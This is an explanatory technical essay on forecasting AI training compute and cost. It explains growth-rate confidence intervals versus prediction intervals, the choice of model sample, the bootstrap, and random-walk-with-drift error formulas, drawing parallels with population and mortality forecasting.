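# Uncertainty intervals for forecasts of AI training compute and training cost

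## Compute and cost trends, and what a forecast interval claims

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on a large body of data. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Its training cost is the cost of the chips and electricity used to perform them. Both compute and cost have grown by a roughly steady factor each year, compute since about 2010 and cost since at least 2016, and most forecasts extend the past growth rate.

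A forecast of this kind gives a single number. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) put the cost of GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million. Assuming growth of 2.4 times a year from that figure, they projected a cost of about $1 billion for the most expensive publicly announced model by the start of 2027. A regulator or an investor also needs to know how far the actual cost might be from $1 billion, and with what probability. An interval can give both, provided its author states what it should contain.

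### The two series

Most public figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Developers often leave the number out of their papers, so Epoch AI estimates it in one of two ways, which *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, explains. The first method multiplies chip time by chip speed. ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on a processor with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second, which gives 8.1×10²¹ FLOP if the chips ran at an assumed 30% of peak. The second method, which Epoch AI prefers when enough details are available, counts operations directly. For most language models, the count is 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data.

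A frontier model is one of the most compute-intensive models at its release, but the cutoff varies by dataset. Cottier and colleagues include the 41 models that ranked in the top 10 by compute at release. Epoch AI's current trend for language models uses the top five.

Cost needs more care, because the chips still have value when a training run ends. Cottier and colleagues charge each run only with the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, and this is what "amortized" means. They assume that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), in step with the improvement in newer chips. In their linear approximation, a chip that works on a run for a full year gives up about 32% of its starting value:

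amortized hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (training chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. With energy added, the calculation gives the $40 million for GPT-4, compared with about $800 million to buy the machines. The series leaves out salaries, but Cottier and colleagues estimated them for four models and found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost.

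Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 for that rate in a summary of its findings. The dashboard also reports that training cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, but gives no starting year or interval. Cottier and colleagues, whose data end in December 2023, earlier estimated that cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI still prints this older estimate above a model-by-model cost table that runs to July 2025.

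Over five years, the older rate multiplies cost by 80 and the newer one by 525, and the newer rate falls outside the older one's interval. Part of the gap may come from the choice of models. When Cottier and colleagues dropped the models that ran on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate, their rate rose to about 3 times a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7. The higher rate is also more consistent with the rest of the dashboard. If compute grows 5 times a year while chip performance per dollar improves 1.49 times, spending has to grow about 3.4 times, although the two figures cover different periods. The 2.4 rate is still the better one for a worked example because it has a stated sample, method and interval, but it may not be the better forecast.

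### Logarithms and factors

Neither training compute nor training cost grows by a fixed amount. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-3, from May 2020, cost $2 million to train, GPT-4 cost $40 million, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, cost $500 million. The dollar increases, $38 million and then $460 million, differ greatly, but the growth factors, 20 and 12.5, are at least comparable. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of a quantity with a constant growth rate follows a straight line over time, and a forecaster can apply the ordinary statistics of sums and averages to deviations from that line.

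The slope of that line is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm. For growth of 2.4 times a year the drift is ln 2.4 = 0.875 in natural logs. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the drift, or 0.693 ÷ 0.875 = 0.79 years, about nine and a half months. Dividing the drift by ln 10, which is 2.303, gives 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. The same conversions apply to the other rates:

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Drift (natural log) | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
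|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 1.61 | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Training cost, dashboard figure | no start year given | 3.5× | 1.25 | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| Training cost, Cottier and colleagues | 2016 to 2023 | 2.4× | 0.875 | 9.5 months | 0.38 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.92 | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.40 | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

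An interval of plus or minus some amount in logs becomes "times or divided by" a factor when converted to dollars. Plus or minus 0.693 in natural logs means times or divided by 2, so an interval around a central forecast of $1 billion runs from $500 million to $2 billion. The upper end is twice as far from the central forecast as the lower end in dollars, but they are equally far from it in logs.

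The centre of such an interval is a median, so the actual value is equally likely to fall above or below it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast the unit costs of 53 technologies this way. They chose the median partly because forecasting the mean also requires an estimate of the variance. If costs are lognormally distributed, the mean is always higher than the median, and the gap grows with the spread. A budget set at the median will therefore be too low on average, even if the median is correct.

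### Growth-rate intervals and prediction intervals

A growth-rate interval is a confidence interval for the slope of the fitted line. It shows how precisely the average rate can be estimated from past data, but does not include the scatter of individual values around the line. A prediction interval should contain a future value with a stated probability, so it has to allow for that scatter.

Training costs vary widely around the trend. Google released PaLM 2 two months after GPT-4, and Epoch AI puts its cost at $5 million, an eighth of GPT-4's. Cottier and colleagues fitted a line to 41 models, and it accounts for 58% of the variance in the logarithm of cost.

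An example shows how far apart the two intervals can be. Suppose a training cost of $100 million this year grows 2.4 times a year. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of yearly changes in the natural log of cost around the drift. Assume K is 0.4, a value that does not come from AI data. For comparison, Farmer and Lafond found 0.24 for the cost of transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, a type of computer memory.

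Applying the growth-rate interval of 2.0 to 2.9 directly to next year's cost gives $200 million to $290 million. That range leaves out next year's shock, which would occur even if the true rate were exactly 2.4 and the drift had no error. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, 90% of them fall within 1.645 × 0.4 = 0.66 of zero, a factor of 1.93 either way. With that rate, the 90% prediction interval therefore runs from $124 million to $463 million. In practice, a forecaster must estimate both the drift and K from an estimation window, the m most recent yearly changes. With a window of only eight changes, the interval has to be wider still.

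Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their stated intervals. If a forecaster issues a hundred 90% intervals, about ninety should contain the outcome. Under the example's assumptions, including K = 0.4, the range of $200 million to $290 million would contain about 36 outcomes in a hundred. A single forecast is not enough to judge coverage, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals miss one time in ten.

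An interval also has to come with its probability level. For the 2.4 rate, Epoch AI's web article on the cost study gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1, while the paper gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The two ranges hardly conflict, because they use different probability levels.

### Where the spread comes from

Five things make a future value of compute or cost uncertain:

1. Errors in the data: Epoch AI's 90% bounds on a compute estimate run from a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for speculative cases such as GPT-4, and at 5 times a year a factor of 31 equals about two years of growth.
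2. Error in the fitted drift: the forecaster multiplies the drift by the horizon, the number of years ahead, so any mistake in it grows in proportion, and a short window can leave a large one, as when Epoch AI found 4.4 times a year for notable models between February 2022 and May 2024 with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8.
3. New yearly shocks: in a random walk with drift, the model that Farmer and Lafond use, the path moves each year by the drift plus a new shock, so shocks accumulate and the spread grows with the horizon even if the forecaster knows the drift perfectly.
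4. Autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's deviation to resemble that of the year before: when it is positive, as Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs, high years tend to follow high years and carry the path further from its trend than independent shocks would.
5. Trend breaks, lasting changes in the drift: Epoch AI's trend study found that growth in frontier compute slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year.

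A published growth-rate interval covers the error in the fitted drift and little else. It also assumes that the drift stays constant, which the November dashboard gives some reason to doubt. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023, according to a piece of 29 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Training compute growing by a factor of 5 a year would therefore grow faster than the chip supply. The largest runs can sustain this for a while by using a larger share of the chips or running for longer, but not indefinitely.

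### Why population forecasting is a useful comparison

Demographers have worked on the same problem for longer. Statistical agencies traditionally published a medium projection with a "high" and a "low" variant around it. Lutz and Goldstein (2004), in *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, the introduction to a collection of papers, object that these variants have no stated probability and usually leave out temporary swings such as baby booms. A probabilistic forecast does state a probability. One they cite gives an 80% interval of 29% to 43% for the share of Western Europeans over 60 in 2050, compared with 20% when they wrote. They also say users should be told that such ranges are indicative and depend on the model used, which applies equally to compute forecasts.

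Since the late 1980s demographers have developed two ways of drawing the paths behind these intervals. The first accumulates yearly shocks, as in a random walk. The second, called a random scenario, picks a random target and interpolates a smooth path to it from today's value or growth rate. Shripad Tuljapurkar, Ronald Lee and Qi Li compare the two in the same collection, starting with a population that has no age structure. Each year's population is the previous year's multiplied by a growth factor, so the logarithm of the population after T years is today's log population plus the sum of the T yearly log growth factors. Training cost has the same form, with a typical yearly growth factor of 2.4.

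Given this similarity, it is reasonable to ask whether smooth paths give too narrow a spread for compute and cost, as demographers asked about population. The answer could differ because a population's age structure already fixes part of its near future, while a compute trend depends on a few dozen models and the budgets of a handful of companies. Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li tested their paths only on populations. Applying their comparison to AI is an inference from the shared arithmetic, and the width of any interval still has to come from compute and cost data.

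## Fitting the trend and the interval on its growth rate

Analysts nearly always estimate the growth rate of compute or cost by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each past model's value against its release date. They report the slope with an interval, which shows how much the slope might vary if a different random sample of models were drawn from the same trend. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about which rule to use for choosing models, though that choice can change the slope more than random sampling does.

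### Choosing the models

The widest sample in common use includes every notable model. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it has historical importance, or many people use it. Other samples include only frontier models, defined either as the top 5 or top 10 by compute at release or as models that used more compute than every earlier model. Cottier and colleagues started from 796 notable models. Of these, 276 had a compute estimate and a publication date between October 2015 and December 2023, and 41 of the 276 were in the top 10 at release.

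In Epoch AI's 2024 trend study, training compute for all notable models grew 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For models in the top 10 by compute when released, it grew 5.3 times a year, with an interval of 4.9 to 5.7. The intervals do not overlap, but each may be correct for its own sample. An older definition of the frontier, which kept models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of a two-year window, gives 3.7 times a year on the same data. The exact size of the top group matters much less, as every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 gave a rate between 5.15 and 5.44.

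Individual models can also change the slope of the fitted line. The game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used far more training compute than other models of their time, most of it to simulate games. Epoch AI estimates that frontier compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since about 2018 if these two models are excluded, but 3.3 if they are included, because two very high points near the start of the period flatten the line.

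Almost any entry at the beginning of a dataset ranks in the top 10, because there are few earlier entries to compare it with. Small early entries would then make growth look too fast. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, started their regression in 2019. To avoid this problem, they also searched for earlier machines, but only to determine which ones ranked in the top 10 at the start of that year.

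### The regression and the bootstrap

Once the sample is fixed, the analyst fits the equation

ln(cost) = a + b × release date + deviation

by least squares, which means choosing the a and b that make the sum of the squared deviations as small as possible. The slope b is the drift, and e to the power b is the yearly growth factor. The textbook standard error of the slope is

standard error of b = s ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

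where s is the standard deviation of the deviations. Less scatter, more models or a longer period all make the interval narrower. A 90% interval extends about 1.7 standard errors either side of the slope.

A reader can often check a published interval against this formula. The slope divided by its standard error equals √(R² × (n − 2) ÷ (1 − R²)), where n is the number of models and R² is the share of variance the line accounts for. For Cottier and colleagues' cost series, R² is 0.58 and n is 41, so the ratio is 7.3. Their slope is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which makes the standard error 0.052 and the 90% interval 0.29 to 0.47. That is growth of 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, which matches the interval they published.

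Epoch AI's trend study uses the bootstrap, which replaces the formula with repeated sampling:

1. Draw models at random from the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, until the draw is as large as the sample. Some models will appear twice or more, and in a sample of 42 about 36% will not appear at all.
2. Fit the line to this draw and write down its slope.
3. Repeat many times. The trend study does it 1,000 times.
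4. Sort the slopes and read off the 5th and 95th percentiles, which are the ends of a 90% interval.

Readers need to check which percentiles each interval spans before comparing two of them. Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018 gives a range of 3.74 to 4.62 from 500 draws. The ends are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so it is an 80% interval. The trend study gives a range of 3.1 to 7.3 for top language models since mid-2020, which is labeled 90% in the text but 80% in a summary table.

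The bootstrap does not require the deviations to follow a normal distribution. But like the formula, it treats each model as independent evidence, so the interval is too narrow if models released close together tend to deviate from the line in the same direction. Resampling also cannot make up for a small sample. When Epoch AI fitted only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, the growth rate was 10.9 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.0 to 62.6.

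### The published fits and their replacements

Epoch AI's undated *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fits a compute trend to frontier language models alone. The sample is 42 models from 2020 onwards that ranked in the top 5 by compute at release. Compute grows by a factor of 4.8 a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1 to 5.6 and an R² of 0.91. The textbook formula would give an interval of 4.2 to 5.5. Epoch AI now rounds the growth factor to 5. For notable models as a whole, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, gives a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, slightly above the 4.1 in the 2024 study.

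The 2024 cost figures are also out of date. Besides the main estimate, Cottier and colleagues priced the same kind of training runs at cloud rental rates. The costs were about twice as high on average, but the growth rate hardly changed, at 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's dashboard gives a newer rate of 3.5 times a year without an interval, so a forecaster who adopts it needs another source for the interval's width.

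Pilz and colleagues measured the purchase cost of the hardware in the leading AI supercomputers. They fitted a trend to 57 machines that ranked in the top 10 by performance and began operating between January 2019 and March 2025. They estimate that the cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 2.1.

| Series | Sample | Growth per year | 90% interval | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
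| Training compute, all notable models (Epoch AI) | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 | 4.4× |
| Training compute, language models (Epoch AI) | 42 models, top 5 at release, from 2020 | 4.8× | 4.1 to 5.6 | 5× (4 to 6) |
| Amortized training cost (Cottier and colleagues) | 41 models, top 10 at release, to December 2023 | 2.4× | 2.0 to 2.9 | 3.5× (no interval) |
| Training cost at cloud prices (Cottier and colleagues) | 36 models, top 10 at release, to December 2023 | 2.5× | 2.1 to 3.1 | – |
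| Purchase cost of AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | 57 machines, top 10 when first operational, 2019 to March 2025 | 1.9× | 1.8 to 2.1 | – |

### Why the two cost trends differ

Over five years, growth of 1.9 times a year multiplies cost by 25, compared with 80 at the 2.4 rate. Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why their rate is lower than Cottier and colleagues'. The first is that training runs are getting longer. A run that occupies a machine for more of the year uses up more of the machine's value, so the amortized cost rises even if the machine's price does not. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, and 1.9 × 1.4 is 2.7, which lies inside the interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The second reason, the rising cost of research staff, cannot explain the gap because the 2.4 series includes only hardware and energy.

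Longer runs do not seem to explain the whole gap, though. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of buying the hardware for 40 training runs. That cost grew 2.5 times a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.0, which is at least as fast as the amortized cost grew. The gap remains when purchase cost is compared with purchase cost.

The rest probably comes from the samples. Cottier and colleagues' data run from late 2015 to 2023, while Pilz and colleagues' regression covers 2019 to 2025 and includes government machines. The leading system in 2019 was a government machine, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which cost about $200 million. Government machines started large and grew slowly. For company-owned systems alone, the cost rate is 2.06, with an interval of 1.88 to 2.26. The largest company machines also had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed,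 so the price of a whole machine can grow at a different rate from the price of the part that a run occupies.

Differences of this size are common when each variable is missing data for different models. In Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. The product of these rates is 3.6, while a direct fit to compute gives 4.2. Epoch AI attributes the discrepancy to such gaps in the data. A forecaster should therefore use the series that matches the question rather than multiply component growth rates. The amortized series matches questions about the cost of a training run, and the supercomputer series matches questions about the capital needed to build a cluster.

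### From the growth rate to the level

If the slope were the only uncertainty in the running example, which starts from a cost of $100 million this year, the forecaster could simply compound the two ends of the slope's interval:

| Years ahead | At 2.0× a year | Central forecast at 2.4× | At 2.9× a year | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $240 million | $290 million | about 1.2 |
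| 3 | $800 million | $1.4 billion | $2.4 billion | about 1.75 |
| 5 | $3.2 billion | $8.0 billion | $20.5 billion | about 2.5 |

In natural logs, the interval extends about 0.19 in each direction for each year of the horizon, so its width grows in proportion to time. After five years, the upper end is more than six times the lower end. The table still leaves out a good deal.

Applying the growth rate's interval to today's level assumes that the forecaster knows that level exactly. A fitted line pivots around the average release date in its data. If that date was around the start of 2020 for Cottier and colleagues' models, a forecast for the end of 2028 read off their line is nine years from the pivot, although only five years from the end of the data. The slope error alone then amounts to a factor of about 5. Starting from the latest large model, as Cottier and colleagues did when they projected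 forward from GPT-4, avoids the slope error that builds up between the pivot and that model. However, any deviation of GPT-4 from the trend then carries over in full to the forecast.

The table also leaves out the scatter of models around the line, which is large for cost. If release dates are spread evenly over the period, an R² of 0.58 implies a standard deviation of about 0.75 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five or six. Even for next year, a 90% range for the cost of one more top-10 model would then extend more than a factor of ten above and below the trend. The same calculation for the compute fit gives a standard deviation of about a factor of 2 and a 90% range of a factor of three or four either way. These figures apply to any model in the top group, and the most expensive model of each year should vary less. The running example's K, assumed to be 0.4, describes yearly changes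 in a single series like that of each year's most expensive model. Those changes also accumulate over the forecast horizon, while scatter around a fixed line does not.

Fitting the trend to four times as many models over the same period would narrow the interval on the growth rate from 2.0–2.9 to about 2.2–2.65. It would not reduce the scatter of individual models around the trend, so next year's model would be as hard to predict as before.

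### Errors in the estimates

Each cost used to fit the trend is an estimate. Cottier and colleagues put the 90% range for an amortized cost at 0.3 to 4 times their estimate for models trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on Google's TPUs. They could compare only a few estimates with reported costs. For OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, their amortized estimate was $700,000, while the cost calculated from the developers' training log was $1.98 million.

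The effect of such errors on the fitted line depends on their pattern. An error that affects all models equally shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. When Cottier and colleagues changed the assumed yearly loss in hardware value from 0.14 to 0.10 or 0.18 orders of magnitude, the costs moved by 15% or less and the growth rate barely changed. Errors that vary at random from model to model add scatter and widen the slope interval, but do not bias the slope. Errors that change with time do bias it. For example, if companies disclose less each year, the line will be too flat if analysts guess too low for the undisclosed models, and too steep if they guess too high. Resampling cannot reveal this bias, because every draw contains it.

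Random errors are a bigger problem for an estimate of K. A range of 0.3 to 4 times corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8 in natural logs. If the errors in two cost estimates are independent, the change from one to the other has an error of about 1.1, nearly three times the 0.4 that the running example assumes for K. The actual error is smaller, because errors that the two estimates share cancel out in the subtraction. But a forecaster who measures K directly from published cost estimates will probably overestimate it, because the result includes uncertainty about past costs as well as real changes in them.

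### Missing models

The data may be missing some of the largest recent runs. Epoch AI's summary of its findings links to survey data from July 2026, but the largest training run it lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing by a factor of 5 a year, it would have reached about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either no company trained a model of that size, or one did and outsiders don't know how much compute it took.

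If the models missing from the data would have been on the trend, the estimated slope is still roughly right, but the interval is wider than it would be with them included. If companies conceal mainly their largest training runs, the fitted line is too low in recent years and its slope is too small. Losing the highest points also reduces the scatter.

Some small models are also missing from the data. In its projections of how many models will exceed given compute thresholds, Epoch AI notes that models far below the frontier are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. A sample of all notable models therefore leaves out some low-compute models, which reduces the scatter around the trend. If a larger share is left out over time, the fitted slope also becomes steeper. Top-5 and top-10 samples largely avoid this problem.

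The data on supercomputers have even wider gaps. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips and none of Apple's, and they expect that it covers government machines better than company ones. Government machines grew more slowly, so this uneven coverage probably lowers the overall cost growth rate of 1.9. The published interval of 1.8 to 2.1 reflects only chance variation among the sampled machines, so it understates the uncertainty about how fast costs are rising.

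### Selection by record, and GPT-5

A running record is the natural series for forecasting the cost of the most expensive model, but it makes a poor regression sample because it has few points and can never fall. The second property would matter little in the running example, where cost would fall in only about one year in seventy, given a drift of 0.875 and an assumed K of 0.4. With a larger K, a record series would omit many of the downward movements and make the volatility look too small.

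Selecting the models with record costs also tends to select overestimates, because among several models of similar true cost, the one whose cost the analyst overestimated most is likely to set the record. If the size of the errors and the number of competing models stay constant, this raises every record by about the same factor and does not change the slope. The slope becomes too steep if the estimates grow less certain over time or if more models compete for the record.

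The most awkward question is how to treat a period without a new record. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the running record of training cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4. If the rise ended with Grok 4's release in July 2025, cost grew by a factor of 2.7 a year until then. Spread over the whole period to July 2026, the same rise is a factor of 2.0 a year. The two rates differ only because of whether a year with no disclosed record counts as a year with no growth.

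The largest developers do not always use more training compute for each new model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. A running record excludes GPT-5, so the model does not affect the slope or the scatter. A top-5 or top-10 sample includes GPT-5 if it ranks high enough. GPT-5 would then be a low point near the end of the data, which would flatten the slope and increase the scatter. The effect would be greatest in a series of OpenAI's flagship models, because such a series has so few points.

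A company's final training run can shrink even when its spending on compute doesn't. Epoch AI compared three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at all of them. A developer can therefore move compute between the final run and experiments while its total keeps growing. Such a shift changes the measured training compute of its next model without any change in the chips it can afford. When a line is fitted to final runs, a brief shift will appear as scatter and a lasting one as a change in growth.

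## Intervals from a random walk with drift

Suppose this year's most expensive model cost 50% more than the past trend implied. A forecaster has to decide whether next year's cost will return to the old trend or grow from the new, higher level. If costs return to the trend, each year's shock disappears and the interval stays narrow at every horizon. If they grow from the new level, the shocks accumulate and the interval widens with each year of the forecast.

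### Fixed trend or random walk

Farmer and Lafond write both possibilities as equations for y, the logarithm of cost. The first is a fixed trend with independent noise:

y in year t = starting value + drift × t + deviation in year t

Each deviation affects only its own year. The second is a random walk with drift:

y in year t = y in year t − 1 + drift + shock in year t

Each year starts from the previous year's value, so the shocks add up:

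y in year t = starting value + drift × t + sum of all shocks up to year t

With trend growth of 2.4 times a year, the fixed trend predicts that cost will grow only 1.6 times in the year after the 50% surprise, which brings it back to the trend line. The random walk predicts growth of 2.4 times from the higher level, so its forecasts for all later years are 50% higher than they were before the surprise.

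The two models give very different intervals even when the yearly changes are equally volatile. In the running example, K is 0.4. Under a fixed trend, each yearly change is affected by two deviations from the trend, this year's and last year's, so a single deviation has a standard deviation of 0.4 ÷ √2, or 0.28. If the forecaster knows the trend exactly, the 90% interval extends a factor of 1.6 above and below the central forecast, whether the horizon is one year or five. Under a random walk with a known drift, the factor is 1.9 at one year and 4.4 at five.

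Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk over a fixed trend because on average it forecast unit costs more accurately, especially at short horizons. Many of their series have only 15 or 20 points, too few for a formal test to tell the two models apart. Series of AI training costs are even shorter, so the choice has to depend partly on what makes those costs change. A company that buys a larger cluster still owns it the next year, which favors the random walk. But when a training run slips from December to January, it lowers one year's figure without affecting the later level, which favors the fixed trend.

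### Deriving the forecast error

Farmer and Lafond assume that the shocks are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation K. With an estimation window of m yearly changes and a horizon of h years, the error of the forecast follows in seven steps:

1. The estimated drift is the average of the m yearly changes. The values in between cancel, which leaves the latest log cost minus the log cost m years earlier, divided by m.
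2. The forecast is the latest log cost plus h times the estimated drift.
3. The actual value will be the latest log cost plus h times the true drift, plus the sum of h new shocks.
4. The difference between the two is h × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of h new shocks.
5. Variances of independent shocks add, so the sum of the new shocks has a variance of h × K².
6. The error in the estimated drift is an average of m past shocks and has a variance of K² ÷ m. Multiplying the error by h multiplies its variance by h squared.
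7. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (h + h² ÷ m)

The first term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The second comes from error in the estimated drift and grows faster as the horizon lengthens. With eight past annual changes, the second term makes up 11% of the variance at one year and 38% at five. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the window of past data. For a horizon of h years and a window of m annual changes, including the drift's error multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + h ÷ m).

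The forecaster also has to estimate K, from the spread of the same m changes around their average. A short window can by chance contain only quiet years, and the estimate of K will then be too low. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. In logs, the interval is

central forecast ± t × estimated K × √(h + h² ÷ m)

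For a 90% interval from eight changes, t is 1.895, compared with 1.645 for the normal distribution. With only four changes it is 2.35.

### The interval for the running example

The table below applies the formula to the running example, as if a forecaster had estimated the assumed K of 0.4 from eight yearly changes. The three middle columns give the factor by which the 90% interval extends above and below the central forecast as each source of error is added.

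| Years ahead | Central forecast | New shocks only | Plus error in the drift | Plus error in K | 90% interval, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240 million | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | $107 million to $536 million |
| 3 | $1.4 billion | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 | $300 million to $6.4 billion |
| 5 | $8.0 billion | 4.4 | 6.5 | 8.7 | $920 million to $69 billion |

Ignoring both estimation errors makes little difference at one year. At five years, it narrows the interval to between $1.8 billion and $35 billion, halving the factor in each direction. Compounding only the published growth-rate interval of 2.0 to 2.9 gives a five-year factor of about 2.5, which is smaller than the factor from new shocks alone.

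These results depend heavily on the assumed K. Doubling K squares the factor. With K at 0.2, the five-year factor is 2.9 and the interval runs from $2.7 billion to $23 billion. With K at 0.6, the factor is 26 and the interval runs from about $310 million to about $200 billion. The length of the window matters less, unless the window is very short. With K at 0.4, the five-year factor is 24 for a window of four changes and 6.0 for a window of sixteen.

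The estimated drift depends only on the first and last values in the window, so an error in the last value affects both the forecast's starting point and its growth rate. If the last cost estimate is 50% too high, the forecast starts 50% too high and is 93% too high after five years.

### Mortality forecasts and the missing drift error

Demographers use the same model for death rates. In 1992 Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter proposed a method that reduces the death rates of all age groups to a single yearly index:

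log death rate at age x in year t = average for age x + sensitivity of age x × index in year t + error

The index falls as mortality improves, and the forecaster extends it as a random walk with drift. Lee and Carter allowed for other time-series models, but Girosi and King (2007) observe in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method* that forecasters have used the random walk almost exclusively. They also note that the usual standard error grows with the square root of the horizon and would be larger if it included estimation uncertainty.

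A worked example in *The Lee-Carter Model* (2017), a set of course notes, shows how much the error in the estimated drift can matter. For the United States, the mortality index has a drift of −0.365 a year and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.652. The notes give the index forecast for 2050, 61 years after the starting point, a standard deviation of 5.09. That is 0.652 × √61, so it covers only future shocks. If the drift was estimated from the 54 yearly changes between 1933 and 1987, the period of the mortality data in the notes, adding its error would raise the standard deviation to 7.4. The notes put life expectancy in 2050 at 84.3 years, with a 95% interval of 80.7 to 87.7. That interval is close to the one in Lee and Carter's paper, which suggests that the paper also left out the drift's error.

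Other demographers do include it. In the collection edited by Lutz and Goldstein, Nan Li, Ronald Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar simulate 1,000 future paths of the index. For each path they first draw a drift at random from the range that the data allow, and then add the yearly shocks. They show the error in K by repeating the interval with a high and a low value of K, whereas Farmer and Lafond blend that error into one wider interval. Repeating the interval shows readers how uncertain its width is, but leaves them with three intervals and no single probability statement.

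A reader can often tell from the widths of published random-walk intervals whether they include the error in the estimated drift. The ten-year interval is 3.2 times as wide in logs as the one-year interval if that error is left out, and 4.5 times as wide if it is included and the drift is estimated from a window of eight changes.

Nan Li and colleagues also show that the error in the drift depends on the length of the period, not on the number of observations. Analysts of AI data often have dozens of models from a few years, but if the underlying trend is a random walk, extra models between the first and last dates add almost no information about the drift. With K at 0.4 and eight years of data, the 90% interval for a growth rate of 2.4 would be about 1.8 to 3.1, regardless of the number of models.

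### Random walks kept within bounds

Over long horizons a random walk can produce impossible values, a problem demographers first met when forecasting fertility. Nico Keilman and Dinh Quang Pham explain in the same collection that unchecked intervals for the number of children per woman can become extremely wide, so forecasters adjust them. One group discarded every simulated path that left the range of 0.5 to 4 children. Joop de Beer and Maarten Alders first obtained a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.8 for the Netherlands in 2050. After studying fertility by birth order, they used their judgment to replace it with 1.1 to 2.3, which is a little over half as wide.

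Goldstein, Lutz and Pflug (1994), in *Estimating the Uncertainty in Population Projections by Resampling Methods*, built limits into the random walk itself. They drew the yearly steps in fertility from past changes, after removing any trend, and kept the rate between 1.3 and 2.1 children per woman in Austria and between 1.4 and 2.3 in the United States. When a path reached a limit, they chose the sign of the next step to move it back into the range. Few paths left the range in trial runs without limits, so the limits hardly affected the spread at first. In the very long run, the limits stop the spread from growing and pull the average toward the middle of the range. Goldstein and his colleagues wanted this pull because they considered the midpoint the most likely value.

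Fertility in their model had no trend, whereas training cost rises steeply, so a limit affects its forecast differently. Suppose, for illustration, that no company could spend more than $50 billion on one training run. In the running example, about 8% of outcomes would exceed that limit after five years, so imposing it would lower the top of the interval and leave the rest almost unchanged. Shortly after the seventh year, however, the central forecast reaches $50 billion. From then on, most paths would be held just below the limit, and the interval would shrink even though the forecaster had learned nothing new. A forecaster who puts a ceiling on a growing series is therefore predicting that growth will end, and needs separate evidence for that prediction.

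### Choosing K from a short series

A direct estimate of K from eight yearly changes is very imprecise. If the estimate is 0.4, a 90% interval for the true K runs from 0.28 to 0.72. The Student t distribution allows for this imprecision on average, but it does not show whether a particular estimate is too high or too low.

With fewer points, the estimate can be almost meaningless. Nan Li and colleagues give a formula for estimating K from as few as three observations at unequal intervals. They applied it to Chinese mortality in 1974, 1981 and 1990 and put the relative error of their estimate at 25%. That is probably much too low, because three observations leave only one independent deviation from a straight line, however many years they span. For three consecutive years, their formula gives a relative error of 71%.

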